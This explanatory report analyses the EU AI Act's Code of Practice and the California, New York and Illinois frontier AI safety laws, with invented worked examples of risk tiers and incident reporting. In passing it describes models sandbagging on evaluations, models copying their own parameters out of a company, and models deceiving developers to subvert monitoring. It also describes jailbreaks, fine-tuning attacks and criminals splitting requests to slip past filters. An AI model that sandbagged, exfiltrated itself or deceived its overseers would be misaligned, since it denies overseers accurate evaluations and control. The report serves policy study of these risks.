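Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations in the full process to be rigorous, which means internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. Large samples, repeated runs and keeping the test questions out of the training data all help with this. External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that other researchers can get the same result with the same materials.

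Tests must also draw out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. A model may score badly because it refuses the task, lacks suitable tools or runs out of time. It may also recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators therefore have to try methods such as better prompts, extra tools, more computation per answer and further training. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the attackers in the company's own scenario and give the model the kind of tools it would have in real products.

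If the company's case for release relies on safeguards, the evaluators have to attack those as well.

The Code is unusually specific about the resources evaluation teams need. Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work would be suitable evidence of this expertise. Teams also need enough computation for long and repeated runs, engineers who can track down bugs that make a model look weaker than it is, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, the Code considers at least 20 business days an appropriate amount of time for evaluation, which constrains companies that want to release quickly.

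### When outsiders must test the model

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must have qualified outside evaluators test it, in addition to doing its own testing. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company, and they are entitled to the same standard of access, time and resources as its own team.

A company may skip outside testing under one of two exceptions if it searched early for testers, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test a frontier model for, say, biological risks, so this exception may come up quite often.

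The other situation is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. Broadly, the company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk), and the company must not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

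The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full process or have been on the market before July 2025. The company must also know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore be the reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. Comparing against an older model is reasonable for a small model that does less than products people have used for years without disaster, but it doesn't help a company whose new model is its most capable yet.

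After release, the company must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exemption applies. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, developers use their risk analysis to decide whether the risks are acceptable, mainly by means of risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, defines tiers as categories based on expected harm that fix in advance which safeguards will apply. For example, it suggests that an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance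 of the second might not be.

The Code requires less than this. A signatory must define its tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of harm. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them, so that the signatory has decided in advance what it will do if the model improves. The signatory must set tiers for the four compulsory risks, but can use different criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit them.

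The company must then add a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves after the assessment or attackers get around the safeguards. The Code does not specify the margin's size.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce the risk by adding safeguards and, where necessary, restricting, withholding or recalling the model. It must then repeat the assessment from the beginning.

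### A worked example

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example wants to release a new model that is good at programming. The Code provides the steps but no figures, so all the numbers here are invented. The laboratory's Framework sets three tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | What the model can do | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploit at least half of 50 published software flaws | Train the model to refuse obvious requests for attacks |
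| 2 | Break into at least half of 20 simulated company networks without human help | Add safeguards until the expected extra damage is below €30 million a year |
| 3 | Find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended system | Withhold the model |

The code requires developers to assess the risk of cyber offence, so the laboratory goes straight to writing a scenario. In it, five criminals with ordinary programming skills use the model to break into a hospital group's network, encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom.

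The laboratory consults police data and security experts for background information. About 20 such gangs make an attempt each year. Without the model, a gang has a 20% chance of getting into the network, then a 30% chance of reaching the important machines, then a 50% chance of encrypting the records before anyone notices. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of success, or 0.6 successful attacks a year across the 20 gangs.

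In the evaluations that follow, the model at first breaks into only 4 of the 20 simulated networks because it often refuses or runs out of time. The engineers train it not to refuse, allow longer runs and add hacking tools that the gang could easily download. The model then breaks into 9 networks, or 45%.

That is still below the 50% line for Tier 2. But with only 20 networks, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 50%. The Framework has a safety margin of 15 points, so it treats any score of 35% or more as Tier 2. Without the extra elicitation, the laboratory would have put the model in the wrong tier. The laboratory also has to hire outside evaluators, because the new model scores higher than any of its older models.

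A human uplift study then suggests that the model raises the gang's chance of getting in to 60% and its chance of reaching the important machines to 50%. The chance of success is now 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, which means 3 successful attacks a year instead of 0.6. If each attack costs €50 million, the 2.4 extra attacks add €120 million in expected damage a year. That is four times the laboratory's limit, so the laboratory is not allowed to release the model as it stands.

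The laboratory adds filters and monitors accounts for suspicious activity. In tests, these safeguards stop 80% of attempts, which would cut the extra damage to €24 million. But criminals share tricks, so the Framework assumes that twice as many attempts will get through in practice, which raises the figure to €48 million. The laboratory therefore restricts the most dangerous functions to customers whose identity it has checked. The safeguards now stop 90% of attempts in tests. Even with twice as many getting through in practice, the extra damage is €24 million, which is low enough for the model to go on sale as far as this risk is concerned.

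The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If the model raised the chance of getting in only to 30%, the extra damage before any safeguards would be €45 million, not €120 million. The conclusion depends just as much on the €30 million limit. With a limit of €150 million and the same evidence, the laboratory could have released the model without any of these safeguards.

### Should developers set their own limits?

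The main objection to the Code is that a company chooses its own risk tiers, though it must justify them, and it makes money by releasing models. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of limits an important political question that governments have so far left to the companies. Papadatos compares AI with aviation, where the American regulator, rather than airlines or aircraft makers, sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

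In the second draft, the drafters explained why they were leaving companies some discretion. They argued that nobody yet knows the best way to make these models safe, so the Code should encourage providers to compete in finding better methods and should accept a less burdensome method that works equally well. They also wanted requirements that could keep up with the technology and that companies could not satisfy by gaming a poorly chosen measure. When they published the final text, they mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They did not say which constraints, but one may be that Article 55 sets no limit on risk for the Code to elaborate.

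Papadatos, who would like regulators to set explicit limits eventually, agrees that setting them for every risk is hard while the science is so young. Aviation regulators can work from decades of accident records, but no comparable records exist for loss of control, so a numerical limit set by the EU would be little better than a guess.

Still, these are mostly reasons for letting companies choose their methods. A company can invent a better way to measure cyber risk without deciding how much damage to hospitals is tolerable. The argument that the science is immature is also much weaker for some risks than for others. Caputo and colleagues single out cybersecurity as a field where numerical limits may already be feasible, because it has established methods and systems for reporting incidents, and because small harms will probably appear before large ones. The Commission could set limits for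 cybersecurity first and leave the other risks until the evidence improves.

Common limits would have another advantage, because a strict limit at one company achieves little if others can set lax ones. In the example, a criminal gang that the laboratory turns away can go to a competitor with a more relaxed Framework.

The Code restrains companies to some extent, but less than CSET suggests. CSET stresses that companies must fix their risk tiers in advance, which should stop them from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. But a signatory may update its Framework at any time if it records what it changed and why, and nothing in the text forbids it from loosening a tier when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The AI Office would learn of the change within five business days and could challenge it, since every update must keep the Framework at least "state-of-the-art".

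A developer can also write a document in the Code's format without making anything safe. METR (2025) added a warning to the November version of its sample Framework that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. This is weak evidence against the Code, because METR also warns that the sample may not fully comply with it. But an official who receives a document in this format has to be able to tell whether the measures it describes would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

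The case for letting developers set their own limits depends on the AI Office having the expertise to reject bad ones. The drafters knew this and called for the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. More than a year later, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including the evaluation results (letter described in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

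## How the EU code tells developers to reduce and report risk, July 2025

Commitments 5 and 6 of the Code cover safeguards. Commitments 7 to 10 determine who inside the company is responsible and what evidence the AI Office sees. The Office needs enough evidence to recognise a bad risk assessment before it can reject one.

### Safeguards that withstand attack

Commitment 5 contains a single measure, which requires signatories to adopt appropriate safeguards. Samwald and colleagues specify that these must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and give two examples of such pressure. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. In a fine-tuning attack, someone retrains the model until it stops refusing.

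The company must also take into account how it releases the model. If the laboratory from the earlier example runs its model only on its own servers, it can filter questions and answers and close a loophole soon after finding it. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model without the filters and retrain it cheaply. Refusal training that is adequate for a model kept on the laboratory's servers may therefore give almost no protection once the parameters are public.

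The Code lists several safeguards as examples. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, which should remain effective after the model's parameters are published better than refusal training does. It can also give access to vetted customers first, or delay releasing the parameters. None of these is compulsory, and the Code does not specify how many attacks a safeguard must stop. In practice, a safeguard is robust enough if it brings the risk within the limits the company set under Commitment 4.

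### Protecting the model from theft

Filters on a company's servers are no help once someone has stolen the parameters. Under Commitment 6, a signatory must therefore write a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least two groups:

- Outsiders who do not work for a state. The Code describes them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.
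- Insiders. These include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have got themselves hired. They also include AI models, since a model might try to copy its own parameters out of the company.

The company must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. The Code does not mention foreign intelligence services, so each company has to judge whether to expect them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives one possible answer. For a model capable of damaging cyberattacks, it uses SL3, a security level from the research organisation RAND that the draft describes as preventing theft by "most malicious attackers".

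An appendix lists the defences. Some are ordinary office security measures, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates, and others are specific to AI. The company must keep a register of every device that stores the parameters, encrypt the parameters in storage and in transit, and check at least every six months who has access. It must also run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) so that the models cannot copy themselves elsewhere.

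One suggested method is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes. A thief copying it through a connection capped at one megabyte per second would need more than four and a half days, which gives the security team time to notice.

A company may replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase in defences as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available free.

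### The Model Report

The Framework covers all of a company's models, while a Model Report covers one, or several if their assessments make sense only together. The report first describes how the company built the model, how people are expected to use it and how it is supposed to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions. The company must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins.

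The most important part is a detailed justification of why the company considers the risks acceptable. The company has to say how large its safety margins are, who influenced the decision to proceed, and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold. For the laboratory's coding model, one such condition might be criminals getting past its filters at more than twice the rate seen in tests.

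The supporting evidence includes the results of all relevant evaluations and an explanation of how the company ran them. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. For each relevant evaluation, it provides at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A score of 20% on a hacking test might mean that the model is bad at hacking or that a broken tool stopped it from trying, and reading the samples may help an official tell which.

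The company attaches any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. It also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and anything it has learned that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient training method.

The company must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market. It may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim version with the justification and any wider changes in risk. The AI Office does not have to approve a model before release, so it may first see the full evidence on release day or up to three weeks later.

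The code requires an updated report for any event that calls for a new full assessment, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a better testing method. If the company is changing the model, it must update the report before releasing the changed version. For the most capable models, the company must also update the report every six months unless the model has not changed, the company will release a more capable one within a month, or the model is similar to one already judged safe.

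These requirements specify the contents of a report but not a common format. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argues that companies have so much discretion over methods, baselines and reporting formats that officials struggle to compare their biological tests. This is a serious weakness, since comparing companies is one of the few ways the AI Office could notice that one of them has been unusually lenient with itself. The paper also finds that companies have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which selected customers get a version with different restrictions.

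### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities. The Code also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be adequate if it suits the risks:

- Oversight means supervising how the company manages risk. A committee of the board does this, or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks and the response to incidents. It belongs to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product.
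- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking on them, including by carrying out risk assessments. An executive such as a chief risk officer does this, and must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance means telling the board whether the whole arrangement works. A head of internal audit might do this, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

Suppose the laboratory's head of product wants to release the coding model before a competitor does. She is responsible for the risk, so she cannot leave it to the safety team. The chief risk officer, who has no sales target to meet, checks her case for release and can challenge it. The board committee supervises them both, and the head of audit later checks whether the tests took place as described. The Code does not expressly give the chief risk officer a veto, so how well the arrangement works may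 depend on whether the board listens to him.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a European Commission legal analysis from October 2026, gives guidance on this. It concentrates on how to divide the four responsibilities, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification. It sets priorities for carrying out each part of Commitment 8 and provides a detailed checklist for dividing the responsibilities. A provider has to settle that division early because its Framework must describe it. The analysis also applies *effet utile*, the principle that lawyers should read a rule in a way that makes it effective in practice. Under this principle, appointing a chief risk officer without staff would hardly be enough.

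The Code also requires boards and executives to make sure that the people responsible for risk have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. These are only examples, but EU whistleblower law applies separately.

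*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published policies and found that few described an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this point for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions, but its policy did not make clear whether the officer makes those decisions or challenges them. The Code's model arrangement gives those jobs to different people. On reporting risks to senior management and the board, Amazon scored 50%, and xAI and Cohere scored zero. The scores reflect what companies published, so some may have had better arrangements than they described.

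### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the harms in the table below, except cybersecurity breaches, which the Code adds. Developers do not need to file a separate report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

The Code's time limits run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

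| Kind of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

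The code gives developers more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, probably because the deadlines reflect how urgently the authorities may need to act rather than how bad the harm is. A stolen model or a failed power grid can do more damage with every hour that passes.

The company must report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even indirectly. It must also look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and social media, and tell customers and others how to report them.

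The law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be to require a report, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* pointed out in September 2026, after OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident. The Commission's draft guidance on the definition of a serious incident covers only high-risk systems and, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, does not address the separate duty of model providers.

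For providers that have not signed the Code, the only time limit is Article 55's "without undue delay". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that a 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give codes general validity, so it can no longer extend a code to everyone.

### One incident from first report to last

Suppose a criminal gang uses the laboratory's coding model, despite its safeguards, to break into a hospital group on 3 March and encrypt the patient records. The hospitals restore the records from backups within a week. On 12 March, the police tell the laboratory that they have found the gang's conversations with the model. The reporting period starts that day, nine days after the attack.

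The laboratory first has to decide which deadline applies. It would have two days to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but the hospitals have their records back. The attack is still a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report is due by 17 March. A cautious laboratory would report by 14 March anyway, in case the AI Office considers the disruption irreversible.

The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. If a patient dies after an ambulance has to go to a more distant hospital, and nobody knows yet whether the delay caused the death, the developer reports the death without having to wait for the answer and says that the cause is uncertain.

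If the laboratory files on 17 March, it must send an update at least every four weeks, so by 14 April and 12 May. By April, its engineers have found that the gang split the attack into small requests, each of which the filters classified as harmless. They build a monitor that examines whole conversations, test it, and have it running by 20 May. The laboratory also updates its Model Report, because the incident has undermined its case that the risk was acceptable.

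An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The laboratory reaches that point on 20 May, so the final report is due by 19 July. The report must add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the gang used and how they got around the safeguards. It must also cover any connected patterns, such as failed attempts at the same trick from 14 other accounts. The laboratory must then keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

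The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, says one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

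Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should encourage companies to report early, but act legal is not sure that the principle will hold in practice. Reporting also doesn't give a company immunity. If the incident happened because the company ignored its own Framework, the final report will contain much of the evidence against the company.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

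Commitment 10 covers records and publication. For at least ten years after a model goes on the market, the company must keep detailed descriptions of its architecture, its evaluations, its safeguards and, as far as the company knows, the systems that use it. The company must also be able to show how it made its key decisions on risk, but it need not collect this material in one place until the AI Office asks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

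The public sees much less:

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | The full text, apart from anything that national security law requires the company to remove | A summary of the results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Available reports, as far as confidentiality allows | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish and choose to |
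| Incident reports | All of them; national authorities also receive them where applicable | Nothing required |
| Technical records and records of decisions | On request | Nothing required |

Even a summary is required only if necessary, and the company makes the first judgement about whether it is. The company may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts at least 20 developers that have issued public reports on subjects such as how they identify and reduce risks.

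Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, objects that companies do not have to disclose some of their most important choices as choices. These include what they mean by "safe", what they accept as a conclusive test and when they stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Her objection slightly overstates what companies that have signed the Code can withhold from the AI Office. They must justify their risk limits in the Framework and their decision to proceed in the Model Report, and keep track of other key decisions. But researchers and journalists have no right to see any of this in full.

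There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Publishing a transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen would be dangerous, and publishing a full description of a company's security would help thieves. Companies may also tell the AI Office more about failures and future products if they know that the Act's confidentiality rules keep that information from competitors.

These reasons apply more to some parts of a report than to others. If the laboratory disclosed that it tolerates €30 million a year in extra damage from cyberattacks, or that it spent 20 days testing, criminals would learn almost nothing useful, but outsiders could compare the figures with those of other companies and ask why they differ. The Code allows a company to publish this information but does not clearly require it.

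Still, the AI Office sees more of developers' risk assessments than most authorities do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* covers twenty jurisdictions, and fewer than a quarter of their provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority.

### Lighter terms for small firms and familiar models

Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may put less detail in their Model Reports if they lack the capacity for more. They can assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and the board itself can check the risk process instead of relying on an audit department. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. But they must still assess the same four compulsory risks and report incidents by the same deadlines.

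The other concession is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, under the test described earlier. Its provider can skip outside evaluation and does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all of a provider's models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its Framework either.

A model can lose this status even if it hasn't changed. For example, if the company discovers that the reference model is more dangerous than it thought, every model compared with it loses its basis for lighter treatment. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete all the work it skipped.

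## Laws in the United States, South Korea and China, 2023 to 2026

The American companies that signed the EU's Code also face safety laws in the United States, so far only from the states. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable ("frontier") models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. New York and Illinois then copied most of SB 53, often word for word.

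### Which developers California covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 trillion parameters to pass 10^26, by the formula given earlier. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples is in the EU's upper tier but far below California's threshold.

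A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much computation. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory controlled by a big technology company therefore counts as large. Investors' money isn't revenue, so a start-up that has raised $5 billion but sells almost nothing doesn't meet the threshold.

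Large developers have most of the duties. Smaller developers must still publish a basic report with each model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on civil penalties names only large developers, so the state cannot fine smaller ones under this law, even if they publish nothing.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update these definitions. Only the legislature can then change them.

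### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably and materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

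A model does not create a catastrophic risk by repeating what anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. Lawful federal government activity and falls in a company's share price are also excluded.

California's definition leaves out many risks, including the earlier example of criminals using a laboratory's coding model to attack hospitals, at a cost of €50 million per attack. Even if the model were big enough for the law to apply, each attack would fall far below the $1 billion threshold, and the law does not add separate attacks together. The criminals were also directing the model, which makes it hard to argue that it acted without meaningful human oversight. Under the EU's Code, the same risk was serious enough to stop the release.

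California's list does not include harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. Manipulation would count only if it fit one of the three causes, for instance if a model, acting on its own, committed theft by deception.

### The framework and the release report

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify a catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased parameters, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. The developer must also explain how it handles the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

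The developer reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. California requires more public disclosure of frameworks than the EU, whose Code requires at most a public summary.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time a new or substantially modified model reaches customers. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to get in touch. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. A company that already publishes a "system card", the customary report on a new model, can include all of this information there.

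Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### What the state learns in confidence

Developers often use a new model for their own programming and research before anyone outside has seen it. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The Office has no express right to see the full assessment.

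Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

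The deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

If a rival stole a model's parameters from a signatory of the Code and nobody was hurt, the signatory would have five days to report the theft to the AI Office. California's law would not count the same theft as a critical safety incident, although the stolen model could do harm years later. The law does require developers to report the fourth kind of critical safety incident even if no harm has followed.

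Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office will publish anonymised totals each year.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Other employees who report the same problem have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

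Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### What New York changed

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that one change defined large developers by revenue instead of computation. The act's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk now match California's.

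The differences that remain are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amendment:

- Speed. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so.
- Registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's contacts and main owners, and the company renews it at least every two years. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.
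- A dedicated office. An office in the Department of Financial Services runs the scheme, and large developers share its costs.
- Rulemaking. The office can write regulations, and may consider further reporting and publication requirements.
- Fines. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's act also requires slightly more of the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A company could not easily satisfy this requirement with a page of general principles. But the act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

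The rulemaking power could be the biggest difference, because it lets the office ask for more information without a new law. The limits of that power are less clear. The governor has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act lets the office make rules to implement its provisions, but these all concern transparency and reporting, so a developer ordered to build a kill switch would have a decent argument that the office had exceeded its authority.

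The office is also new, and got its first full-time employee in September 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act. Registration is open, and large developers have until 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect.

### The Illinois audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law and the first to require outside audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum fines as New York's. It also requires companies to register and to renew their registration every year. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

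The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model. California's definition also includes developers who have only started training. Illinois requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement even to develop a frontier model in the state, and New York has the same rule.

The audit requirement is new. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. It is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require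 the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state gets the redacted copy too.

The auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frameworks and reports, which mostly means checking that the company did what it promised. The act does not require the auditor to test the model or decide whether the risk is acceptable. A company whose framework accepts a great deal of risk should therefore pass the audit if it follows that framework faithfully. The outside evaluators in the EU's Code, by contrast, test the model itself.

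An audit of this kind is still useful because it checks the most basic thing about a framework, whether the company follows it. In the other two states, nobody outside the company routinely finds this out.

The Illinois act does not require large developers to have a framework until 2028. It gives no separate start date for transparency reports or incident reports, so those duties appear to begin when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. For a year, a large developer would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though it can probably use its Californian one.

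California lets AI developers choose whether to hire outside assessors. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models and systems. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. The two laws may help create the auditing profession that Illinois will need in 2028.

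### Publishing a plan or reducing the risk

All three state laws mainly require a developer to publish its own plan and follow it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to assess and reduce the risk, regardless of what is in its plan.

Suppose a laboratory tests a large new model for biological risks for two days, finds nothing and releases it. If the laboratory committed to two days of testing in its framework, it has done what it said it would, and California's Attorney General has little basis to object. In the EU, the AI Office could argue that the assessment was inadequate, even if the laboratory had never signed the Code, particularly since 20 business days is the period described in the Code as appropriate for most risks.

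The wording of California's SB 53 allows a developer's safety framework to commit to very little. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess risks, and a developer that writes that it uses none has arguably described its approach. The law also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less, because the state can penalize them for breaking their commitments but not for keeping those commitments modest.

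In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature states that it intends to create more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. There is a good case for starting with transparency. The big developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and the law made this practice compulsory. Anyone can now compare the frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must publish and explain the change, so it cannot quietly drop its commitments.

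This only works if someone notices when a company breaks its commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this, as it gives no state body the power to test a model, whereas the European Commission can test models or demand the underlying evidence. The Illinois audit will fill part of this gap.

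The contrast with the EU is smaller in practice than on paper, because a company that follows the Code also chooses its own risk limits, though the AI Office can reject them. The EU can also impose much larger fines. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

### Federal pre-emption

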